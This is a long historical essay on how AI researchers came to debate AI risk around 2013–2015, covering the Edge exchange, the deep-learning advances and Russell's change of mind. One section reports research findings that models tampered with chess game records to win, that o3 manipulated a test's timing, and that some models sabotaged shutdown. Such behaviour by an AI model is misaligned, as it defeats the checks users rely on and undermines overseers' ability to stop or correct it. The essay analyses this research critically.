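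In November 2014, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, a post from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argued along the same lines. It referred to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. The post and Bostrom both predicted a later arrival than the survey's medians, but called for work to begin anyway, on the view that the problem would take several decades of careful preparation.

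On the survey's figures, waiting to start work on the solution looks bad even to someone who thinks human-level AI will most likely arrive after 2050. If the solution takes twenty years and researchers start in 2014, the chance that human-level AI arrives before they finish in 2034 is about 25 per cent. If they start in 2034 and finish in 2054, the chance is about 58 per cent. Both estimates come from drawing straight lines between the three survey answers.

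The argument is weak where it assumes the problem would take twenty years to solve. MIRI described the problem as harder than managing climate change, but nobody had a way to estimate how long it would take. If five years were enough, there would be much less reason to hurry. Early research could also be wasted, because people who don't know how advanced AI will work may solve a problem that the real machines don't have. The case for a small early effort is much stronger than the case for a large one, since a few researchers cost little and might find out how hard the problem is.

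The roboticist Rodney Brooks started from the same ignorance about dates but gave the opposite advice. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It found that experts had done no better than anyone else, and that predictions tended to put the arrival 15 to 25 years from when they were made. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing and told readers to relax. Yet he was sure that intentionally harmful AI was hundreds of years away, which is odd if nobody knows the dates.

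### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell answered Brooks with an example from physics in which the decisive idea came within hours of an expert's dismissal, rather than centuries later. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, said in a public address that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons break up atoms and release more neutrons.

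Russell's slides make the story tidier than it was. Directly below the two dates of 1933, they quote Szilard's recollection that, as he went home one night, he had little doubt the world was "headed for grief". He was remembering a uranium experiment in March 1939, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942. The idea came a day after the denial, but a working chain reaction took nine years. The longer interval is more relevant to how much warning people would have, though it would still be far too short for anyone who needs several decades to prepare.

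Rutherford's case shows that people can't safely ignore something just because a leading expert calls it impossible, but one case can't show how often such experts are wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, points out that experts have also heralded nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars. AI's own record tends to support his point. Simon and Newell were far too optimistic in 1957, and most of the predictions that Brooks cited had failed because their dates were too early. Someone could use one of these failures to argue the opposite lesson just as convincingly.

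Russell conceded that none of this proved AI would be the end of the world. He asked only for a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. That standard is too low. Runaway nanotechnology and exotic particles, which he also mentioned, might meet it too, so it gives a funder or a student little help in choosing among dangers. The case for worrying about AI has to rest mainly on the argument from misspecified objectives, and the physicists' story only weakens one excuse for ignoring that argument.

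### The Edge exchange

Russell wrote this reply for Edge, a website where John Brockman publishes conversations among scientists and other intellectuals. Brockman had invited comments on a talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who had come to see him about recent warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, was also part of the context. Eighteen people responded, including Brooks, Pinker and Russell.

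Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, objects to thinking of AI as a creature. He likes the techniques, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces. But he dislikes the mythology around them, which he compares to a religion with the arrival of superintelligence as its end of days. He thinks this mythology does practical harm. For example, translation programs rely on fresh examples from millions of human translators, and talk of an independent artificial mind makes it easier not to pay them.

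Lanier imagines small, cheap drones that kill people, sent out in one version by terrorists or bored teenagers and in another by an AI. He says it makes no difference to the victims who sent them, so society should control the drones, which he calls the actuators, and stop worrying about the algorithm. MIRI replied that this was like crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its actuators and not to its intelligence. The reply is fair, because Lanier assumes the AI does exactly what the teenagers do, which rules out any advantage from intelligence. But his advice to control the drones still holds, since a world with fewer of them would be safer whoever was in charge of them. Russell's worry about actuators was broader, because he thought a machine connected to the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of society's infrastructure.

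Lanier was closer to Russell on one matter than either side seems to have noticed. He complained that a recommendation program cannot distinguish measuring people's tastes from changing them, and so becomes a system for finding out which manipulations work. He described the result as "a rise of nonsense" rather than a rise of evil. Russell later used much the same mechanism, in social media, as an example of a machine succeeding at the wrong objective.

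Brooks objected that machines have no intentions. In his Robohub essay, published three days before Lanier's talk appeared on Edge, he gave the example of the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner. It finds its way around furniture, avoids stairs and circles over a dirty patch until the rattle of dirt dies down, but it has no concept of people and treats them like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that a machine would need both intentions and a deep understanding of human goals to be evil towards people. He thought that, with spectacular luck, machines might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

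Russell replied that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, republished most of this passage. A machine can hurt people without malice if they are in the way of its objective, and the Roomba is harmless because it is weak. But part of Brooks's objection holds even without malice, because a machine has to understand people to outwit them, whatever its objective, and no machine in 2014 came close to understanding them. Brooks argues more convincingly that the danger is far off than that it isn't real.

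Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He said that goals are separate from intelligence, and that despots want power because natural selection shaped their brains, not because they are clever. MIRI pointed out that this is the orthogonality thesis. It feared that a machine with an innocent goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, could use all available matter for computers and would have a reason to remove people because they might interfere. Pinker had refuted a view that some of the public held, but not the one in Bostrom's paper.

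The technology writer Kevin Kelly had asked what an AI would gain from making itself unalterable, and MIRI gave Bostrom's answer that doing so would preserve its goals. Kelly had also written that AIs had not yet made a decision that their creators regretted. As a counterexample, MIRI cited the trading programs that almost bankrupted Knight Capital faster than anyone could react. Those programs went wrong because of a botched software update, so they are a poor example of a misspecified objective, but they do illustrate Wiener's older point about speed.

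Pinker dealt with the misspecified objective more directly in later work. Nearly 200 contributors sent Edge essays about thinking machines in January 2015, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. In his essay, Pinker said that a machine could disregard human safety only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. He expected slow progress, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He went further in a 2019 chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calling the scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker considers the ability to weigh conflicting goals and grasp what a speaker means to be part of intelligence.

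The claim about misunderstanding is hard to reconcile with what he had said earlier. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine can understand what its engineers meant and still pursue what they wrote down. In the land example, the machine has no conflict to resolve, because its objective does not include y.

Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer. He notes that deaths from accidents in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. Engineers who raised a machine's ability in small steps would see 60/40 and 70/30 before they saw 100/0. Russell's and Bostrom's arguments require either a jump in ability between one test and the next, or a machine that behaves well in tests because it expects to be corrected otherwise. Both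 are possible, but neither follows from a misspecified objective alone. Pinker's argument requires the accidents to be small enough for people to survive and learn from.

### Misspecified objectives in working models

In 2014 both sides were arguing about machines that nobody had built, but by 2025 researchers could test language models by giving them a task and access to a computer. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, described telling several models to win at chess, the game Omohundro had used in his robot example, against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game without any prompting, for instance by altering the record of where the pieces stood. Older models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not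 work.

The evaluation group METR reported similar behaviour in programming tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster, it sometimes interfered with the way the test measured time. When asked afterwards whether the user had intended this, it consistently answered no. This is evidence against Pinker's view that only a stupid machine would follow a request literally at the expense of its purpose, and against Brooks's assumption that an understanding of human goals was centuries away.

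The evidence about self-preservation is weaker. Palisade also gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including o3, sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, even when told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), but told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. The models had apparently been trying to finish their work under confusing instructions. That is still an instrumental reason to stay on, but clearer instructions could remove it.

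These experiments show that capable models sometimes pursue a stated objective in ways their users would reject, but not that the harm grows with ability, as it does in the land example. The models that cheated at chess unprompted were stronger reasoners than those that needed a hint, but their makers had also rewarded them more for correct answers in training, so greater ability may not be why they cheated.

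## Technical progress and commercial money between 2009 and 2014

Some AI researchers began to worry around 2013. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, thought that faster progress had changed their minds. The arguments of Wiener and Omohundro don't explain the timing, because they had already been in print for years.

In his lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field, and AI researchers found them alarmist. Five years later, he writes, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of them. The slides are undated, but their full title is also the name of a session in the programme included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Selman spoke there on 4 January 2015, alongside Bostrom,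 Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

Few people were better placed to compare the two moods, but Selman does not say how large the fraction was or how he estimated it. He had also helped to organise the conference, and the researchers who travelled to Puerto Rico to discuss the long-term future of AI were not a typical sample. The change he describes was in beliefs about timing rather than danger. More researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, but he found no consensus on what to do about it.

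Selman doubted that AI researchers could copy the biologists of 1975. The biologists' experiments had put people at immediate risk, which physical containment greatly reduced. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors another as it runs.

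### Machines that could see and hear

Selman attributes the change mainly to machine perception "starting to work (finally!)" after more than 50 years. The best-known measurements come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by people recruited online. From 2010 its organisers ran an annual contest in which teams trained programs on about 1.2 million of these photographs and then tested them on new ones. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each new photograph belonged to, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

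The winning program made errors on 28.2 per cent of the photographs in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network called AlexNet and cut the error rate to 16.4 per cent. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the runner-up was about ten percentage points behind. The best of the older methods had therefore made almost no progress in a year. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later recalled that until the 2012 contest mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" AlexNet's type of network.

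The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the winning error rate for naming objects in 2014 as 6.7 per cent. A trained person's error rate is about 5 per cent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and a program beat that figure in 2015. The task was harder when a program also had to mark where the object was in the picture, and the best entry of 2014 failed at this 25.3 per cent of the time.

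Speech recognition had begun to improve earlier. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, pooled the results of research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The groups had switched to a deep network for the part of a speech recogniser that judges which sounds a short stretch of recording contains. On Switchboard, a standard test using telephone conversations, this cut the share of words the system got wrong from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The older method needed nearly seven times as much training data to do as well. On Google's voice input for phones, the network got 12.3 per cent of words wrong, 23 per cent fewer than the best older system.

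The gains were smaller on some tasks. On broadcast news, the error rate fell only from 18.8 to 17.5 per cent, and on YouTube videos the network still got nearly half the words wrong. "Starting to work" was therefore about the right description. The first successes, on a small test of speech sounds, came in 2009, the year the AAAI panel met.

### More computing power, and a surprise

Selman credited much of the breakthrough to hardware. He wrote that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He saw this as support for Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", roughly the view that machines will become intelligent once computers are powerful enough.

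Faster hardware only partly explains the speech results. Hinton and colleagues wrote that both the hardware and the learning algorithms of twenty years earlier were inadequate. They also report a comparison of two networks, each with about 45 million adjustable values. The network with one layer between input and output got 25.7 per cent of the Switchboard words wrong, while the one with seven layers got 19.6 per cent wrong. Researchers needed fast computers to train either network, but much of the improvement came from arranging the same number of values in more layers.

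Selman added in an aside that nobody had predicted the advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This supports Russell's claim that breakthroughs are hard to foresee better than Rutherford's "moonshine" does, because it comes from AI itself. The researchers who gave up on neural networks had expected too little of them, whereas Simon and Newell had expected too much too soon.

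### Why perception mattered to the rest of AI

A planning program can work out how to make tea if someone tells it that the kettle is empty and on the counter. For decades, researchers supplied such descriptions by hand. According to Selman, they developed their techniques for reasoning, search, planning and decision-making on the assumption that perceptual input would "somehow" arrive. Selman considered even Stanley, the robot car that Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, to be driving around "blind". Stanley had sensors for detecting the road and obstacles, so Selman presumably meant that it could not recognise what it was looking at.

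Once a program can recognise the kettle in a video image, it can describe the kitchen to the planner, so a person no longer has to. Selman's example was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. A robot learns from video to recognise what a person is doing, anticipates what the person will do next, and uses existing methods to plan sequences of hundreds of actions.

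Progress in perception could therefore make many older methods useful at once. It also weakened one reason not to worry, which was that a system like a chess program cannot represent the things it would need to interfere with to stay switched on. A robot that perceives rooms, people and switches can represent them, although that does not give it a motive to interfere or the skill to do so.

Selman hypothesized that combining perception, learning and planning would be a "game changer", and he listed common sense among the remaining unknowns. He borrowed Oren Etzioni's example of a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. A person knows that "it" means the table. Programs of the time could not reliably work this out, though current language models can.

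### The Atari system

In December 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London start-up, showed that a deep network could learn both to perceive and to act. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learned to play seven video games from the picture on the screen and the score. The researchers gave it no information about the objects in the games, such as balls, aliens or bullets.

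The program uses the last four images to estimate how many points it can expect to collect after each possible move. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes makes a random one to keep exploring. It then adjusts its estimate towards the points the move earned immediately plus the estimated value of the best next move, with later points counting slightly less. Suppose the program values a move at 5, earns 1 point from it, and then values the best next move at 6. If it discounts later points by a tenth, it raises its estimate for the first move from 5 towards 1 + 0.9 × 6, or 6.4. It also stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it, so that the latest events don't influence it too much.

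The researchers used the same network design and settings for every game, except that the program looked at every third image in Space Invaders instead of every fourth. Looking at every fourth image made the lasers invisible because of the rate at which they blink.

| Game | Random play | Program | Expert person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
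| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program beat earlier learning methods on six games and beat the person on three. The person had played each game for about two hours, while the program trained on 10 million images, which is at least 46 hours of play at the games' normal speed. On each of the last three games in the table, the program scored less than a sixth of the person's score. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to those games needing strategies that extend over a long time.

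A later version of the system impressed Russell, who said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." He explained that a person thinks of unlocking a door as a single step and then works out that it involves fetching the key, but the program worked only with individual joystick movements. He thought that if researchers solved this and one or two similar problems, there might be no major obstacle left before human-level AI. *Agent57* (2020), by Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, described a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

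The Atari program was also a very pure case of Russell's standard model, with the score as its objective. Mnih and colleagues mention an earlier program, produced by simulated evolution, that had exploited design flaws in several of the games, a harmless example of succeeding at the wrong thing. They treat this as a weakness in a rival method, because such tricks would probably stop working if the game varied a little, and do not discuss what a more capable program might exploit.

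### Google, Facebook and DeepMind

Selman's remaining reasons were large engineering teams, such as the one that built IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and commercial interest from Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu "at a scale never seen before in our field". These companies were competing for a small number of people.

In 2012 Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) describes how they auctioned it that December from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid, and Google won with $44 million, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on Metz's book *Genius Makers*. The company had three employees and no product, so Google paid nearly $15 million per employee. The University of Toronto announced the purchase on 12 March 2013 in *Google acquires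 U of T neural networks company*, without giving the price. Google had also just given Hinton's research group $600,000.

Facebook hired LeCun from New York University in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory. It also wanted to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it first, confirming the purchase on 26 January 2014. Google did not disclose the price. Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014), a Reuters report, repeated a figure of $400 million from the technology site Re/code. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put it at more than $500 million. A tianpan.co summary (2026) of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gives $650 million. Even the lowest figure is about nine times what Google had paid for Hinton's company ten months earlier.

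Two people familiar with the deal told Efrati that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure the technology wasn't abused. Abuse is a different danger from a misspecified objective, but the board was an unusual condition for the sale of a start-up, and it shows that somebody in the negotiations took the power of AI seriously.

The board had little visible effect. Three years later The Guardian ran an article titled *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* A DeepMind safety board did meet at least once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. According to Mallaby's account, quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then backed a competitor, OpenAI.

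The spending continued to grow. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist, reports that technology companies spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times more than in 2010. In The New York Times, Gideon Lewis-Kraus described an "arms race" for talent among six companies that had thinned out the top university departments.

### The causes against the calendar

In August 2013, Russell led a panel called "What if We Succeed?" at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, so anything that helped change his mind must have happened before then.

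| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2009 | Deep networks do well on a small speech test |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| March 2013 | Google buys Hinton's company |
| **August 2013** | **Russell's panel at IJCAI** |
| December 2013 | DeepMind publishes the Atari results; Facebook hires LeCun |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
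| January 2015 | Selman reports a change in sentiment |

The Atari results, the DeepMind sale and Bostrom's book all came too late to explain Russell's shift. They may well have influenced other people, including some of Selman's "good fraction", who could have changed their views at any time up to January 2015.

The speech results, AlexNet and the purchase of Hinton's company fit the timing of the shift in attention. In *The Future of AI*, his slides for the 2013 panel, Russell wrote that "progress is accelerating" and that an industrial and military AI race was under way, but he did not mention deep learning or any particular result. His slides of January 2015 list deep learning in speech, vision and reinforcement learning. They also attribute the race to small improvements being worth billions once a product works well enough for people to use. Slides leave out most of what a speaker says,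 so Russell may have talked about AlexNet in 2013. He may also have been worried first and collected the technical evidence afterwards. Quanta Magazine describes the rapid advances as adding urgency to concerns he had long held.

A belief that progress was speeding up did not have to lead to worry, either. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman noted "an acceleration in the fielding of real-world applications" in the same interim report that called large-scale loss of control unlikely. But progress could undermine the most common reason for putting the question off, which was that human-level AI was too far away. This would matter a great deal to someone who already half accepted the argument about misspecified objectives, while anyone who had never come across the argument, or had rejected it, could take the same results as good news.

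Most of the researchers who produced the results saw them that way. When Google bought his company, Hinton told the University of Toronto that he was "extremely excited" to help apply deep learning to "systems that help people". He did not start warning publicly about loss of control until 2023. LeCun became one of the best-known critics of that worry. Their reactions suggest that seeing the progress up close was not enough to cause alarm.

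DeepMind's founders are the main exception, since they worked on some of the most striking results and helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. But one of them, Shane Legg, had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded the company and four years before AlexNet.

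## How individual researchers changed their minds

Researchers with much the same evidence came to worry at very different times, and some never did. Shane Legg worried about superintelligent machines before deep learning had any great success, while Geoffrey Hinton produced some of the greatest successes and stayed optimistic for another decade. Stuart Russell's change of mind is the easiest to check, because he has described it often and his slides and interviews from the time survive.

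### The Beijing panel

On 9 August 2013, Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI in Beijing. The speakers were Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath; Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI; Anders Sandberg of FHI; and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car and served on the 2009 AAAI panel. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013), a blog post written later that month, Bryson recalled that each speaker had at most ten minutes for slides, which left about 45 minutes for an "intense but cordial" discussion.

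Sources differ on whether Sandberg spoke on the panel. FHI, his own institute, left him out of a list of the speakers it posted in December 2015. But FHI had announced him as a panellist before the event, Russell put his name on the opening slides, and IJCAI's *Slides and other material* includes him. Bryson lists him as speaking after her. The most likely explanation is that the 2015 list came from a record of Sandberg's own engagements and named only the people who appeared with him.

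On his slides, Russell quoted Good on the last invention people need ever make. He added that success would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He then asked what the best and worst plausible outcomes were, whether technical or social solutions could change them, and what researchers should do now. The slides do not answer these questions or mention misspecified objectives.

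The speakers argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One optimist, whom Bryson chose not to name, said past disasters had wiped out some groups but never everyone. Bryson answered, "Groups are getting bigger." When someone in the audience asked for recommendations, Russell, as Bryson remembered it, wanted AI researchers to organise as scientists working on biological weapons had under President Nixon, and to do better than the physicists had. Thrun was extremely optimistic.

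Bryson proposed that engineers should not make human-like machines sensitive to social status, so that a machine would neither suffer from being subordinate nor want to be in charge. This would address part of Wiener's worry about the intelligent slave. It would not help with a machine that resists correction only because correction interferes with its objective, since such a machine need not care about status.

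Bryson would have called the topic AI ethics, "but Stuart resisted that". He later made the same distinction in his lecture slides, calling the matter common sense, not ethics. So the two fields were already separating before either had much funding.

The panel's speakers had wondered whether anyone would come, because it was a Friday afternoon, no contributed talks remained, and attendees could go and see Beijing instead. The hall was full, more so than for many of the plenary lectures, and Bryson concluded that AI engineers really cared about the topic. Russell, however, had the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested. Both may be right, since someone willing to spend an afternoon at a panel might not be willing to spend years on work that nobody would fund.

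### The talk at Dulwich

Three months later Russell spoke at Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people without scientific training. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how he offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies, for example from an asteroid, climate catastrophe or pandemic.
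2. Everyone lives forever, because medicine has solved ageing.
3. People invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe.
4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

He chose the fifth, because superintelligent AI would help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. Of the other four, he thought the arrival of aliens was most like the arrival of superintelligent AI, except that AI was much more likely and people had some say over it. He asked the audience to imagine that a superior civilisation had sent notice that it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been "underwhelming".

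In a later talk, Russell turned the comparison into a joke in which humanity answers the aliens' warning with an automatic out-of-office email. The exchange appears in his undated lecture slides, which cite a 2014 article. This is consistent with his memory that he added it after Dulwich.

The comparison works against people who think a distant danger needs no preparation. It is less fair to people who doubt that the danger is coming, because the aliens have announced their arrival and nobody had received such a notice about AI. It also obscures the supposed source of the danger, since aliens would bring their own purposes, while the machine in Russell's main argument has the purpose its engineers gave it. In *AI*, a later talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) used aliens to make nearly the opposite point. He complained that people speak of "making AI safe" as if a spaceship had landed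 and they had to make its contents harmless. He thought that hopeless, and wanted engineers to build systems that are safe from the start.

Russell's memory is less reliable about what was new at Dulwich. He writes in *Human Compatible* that the gallery seemed an appropriate place to try out his ideas "in public for the first time", and he says he ended that talk with the line about the biggest and perhaps last event in history. He had already shown the same line to a full hall in Beijing. He may have meant that Dulwich was his first talk on the subject to the general public, or the first time he used the alien comparison, which is not in the Beijing slides. But anyone relying on the book alone would date his first public statement three months late and would not know that he first raised the question with his own profession.

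### What moved Russell

Russell had kept the question open since his 1995 textbook, so he had no firm opinion to abandon. In *Human Compatible* he writes that by 2013 he was convinced the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He does not say in that passage what convinced him.

He came closer to an explanation in March 2015, when Quanta Magazine asked him what worried him about human-level AI. He said that over the last few years people in the field had gradually refined their arguments about why there might be a problem. The one he found most convincing was that a system might be extremely good at optimising something that "isn't quite right", and he cited Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the planet into a junkyard of paperclips. He gave this interview less than two years after changing his mind, so it is better evidence than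 most of what he has said since. Still, he may have chosen the argument he found most persuasive in 2015 rather than the one that first persuaded him.

Technical progress is the other possible explanation for Russell's change of mind, but his examples do little to support it. Chace, in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, reports a lecture in Cambridge where Russell said that progress was causing "holy cow!" moments even for very experienced researchers. One of the landmarks he cited was the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which had not alarmed him at the time.

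Also in 2013, the campaign group Human Rights Watch emailed Russell about autonomous weapons. TIME reported in 2023 that he then became a vocal advocate of banning them. The email may have made him more willing to campaign, but it does not explain his belief about superintelligence, because a weapon that kills the people its owner wants dead does not have a misspecified objective.

Within three years of the Beijing panel, he had co-written a newspaper article on the risks, drafted the open letter of January 2015 and founded a research centre at Berkeley.

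### The idea on the Paris Metro

Russell joined a choir during a sabbatical in Paris and, by his own account, had to learn his part on the Metro on the way to rehearsal. On one of these journeys, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, he thought that what matters is the quality of human experience, and that the purpose of AI must be to improve it. A machine would have to learn what that quality consists of.

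Sources give different dates for this journey. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial intelligence will do what we ask. That's a problem* (2020) puts it in 2014, some months after DeepMind's Atari results. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, based partly on an interview in 2022, gives "one winter evening in 2014". TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, a summary of a podcast from December 2025, gives 2013. De Quetteville's undated article *Will AI rule the world?* puts it "nearly 10 years ago". The article mentions General Sir Nick Carter as head of the British armed forces, a post he left in 2021, so the phrase would mean about 2012 at the latest, but it is probably imprecise.

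If the idea came to Russell in early 2013, he might have begun to talk about the danger because he thought he had a solution, but if it came in 2014, he was alarmed first. The documents favour the later date. In August 2013 he was asking his panel whether the solution was technical or social, and in February 2014 he told GiveWell that the field still had no technical framework. By March 2015 he was telling Quanta Magazine about a particular method, which he called "the question I'm working on right now". He could still have had the idea earlier, and he told de Quetteville that he had "tucked it away" at first.

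The accounts also differ on what the idea was. In the 2020 version, Russell left the Metro without knowing how machines could learn what people value, and found the answer a few months later when he talked to Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry. In the Pocketmags version, a machine's permanent uncertainty about human objectives was already a key part of the idea he had in Paris. The accounts may differ because people tend to compress a year of thinking into one evening when they retell it.

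The method Russell discussed with Bostrom is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which he had been developing since 1998. The machine watches a person's behaviour and works out what score the person seems to be trying to raise, instead of being given a score itself. In Russell's example, a household robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should learn that coffee is part of what its owner values in the morning.

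On its own, this only gives the machine a better guess at the objective. People stay in control because the machine is still uncertain about it. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a robot, Robbie, that can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. His estimates of the booking's value to her range from −40 to +60, with an average of +10, and not booking is worth 0. He can book at once, do nothing, or ask Harriet and let her switch him off.

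Suppose every value in the range is equally likely. Booking at once is worth +10 on average. If Robbie asks first, Harriet stops him in the 40 per cent of cases where she would dislike the room, and those cases count as 0. In the other 60 per cent, the booking is worth +30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18 on average. Robbie therefore does better by leaving Harriet able to switch him off. If he were certain the room was worth +10, asking would gain him nothing.

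The result depends on Harriet knowing what she wants. When she answers wrongly, she approves the bookings she will hate and rejects the ones she would have liked, which is worth 0.4 × −20, or −8, on average. If she is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, asking is worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, which drops below +10 once *e* passes about 31 per cent. A machine that considered people poor judges of their own interests would therefore have a reason to stop consulting them. Russell told Quanta Magazine that the two main challenges for his approach were that people are irrational and that their preferences change. In an essay for Edge he called people "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", but thought that the mass of written and filmed evidence about human behaviour gave some reason for optimism.

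### Russell in 2026

Russell had to revise his argument for language models, because their developers train them to imitate human writing rather than starting from a written objective for the world. In his 2024 talk, he reasoned that people write in pursuit of goals, so a good imitator is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. He pointed to chatbots that had tried to persuade users to marry them, a normal human goal that is deviant in a machine.

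He also said in that talk that AI researchers were still missing many basic concepts. By November 2026, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he thought AGI was one to four years away, citing AI's recent results in mathematics as a reason. He doesn't think a slower pace would be enough. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants governments to forbid developers to release a system until they have shown that it meets safety requirements, as governments do with aeroplanes and medicines.

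Some of Russell's recent claims are looser than his earlier work. At a summit in New Delhi in February, reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he compared a limit of one failure in 10 million a year for nuclear power stations with the 60 or 70 per cent risk of extinction that some AI engineers had mentioned to him, and concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". On Mint's figures, even certain extinction would be a factor of only 10 million. Nobody else can check what the engineers told him. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he says that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation. The shutdown experiments of 2025 support a weaker claim, since the resistance disappeared in one of them once the instructions were clear.

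The same interview contains a more careful account of how people might lose control. It could happen suddenly, or gradually, as office workers, companies and governments hand over one task after another until they can no longer do without the machines. The gradual version does not require hostile machines and is the enfeeblement in Forster's story.

### Legg and Horvitz

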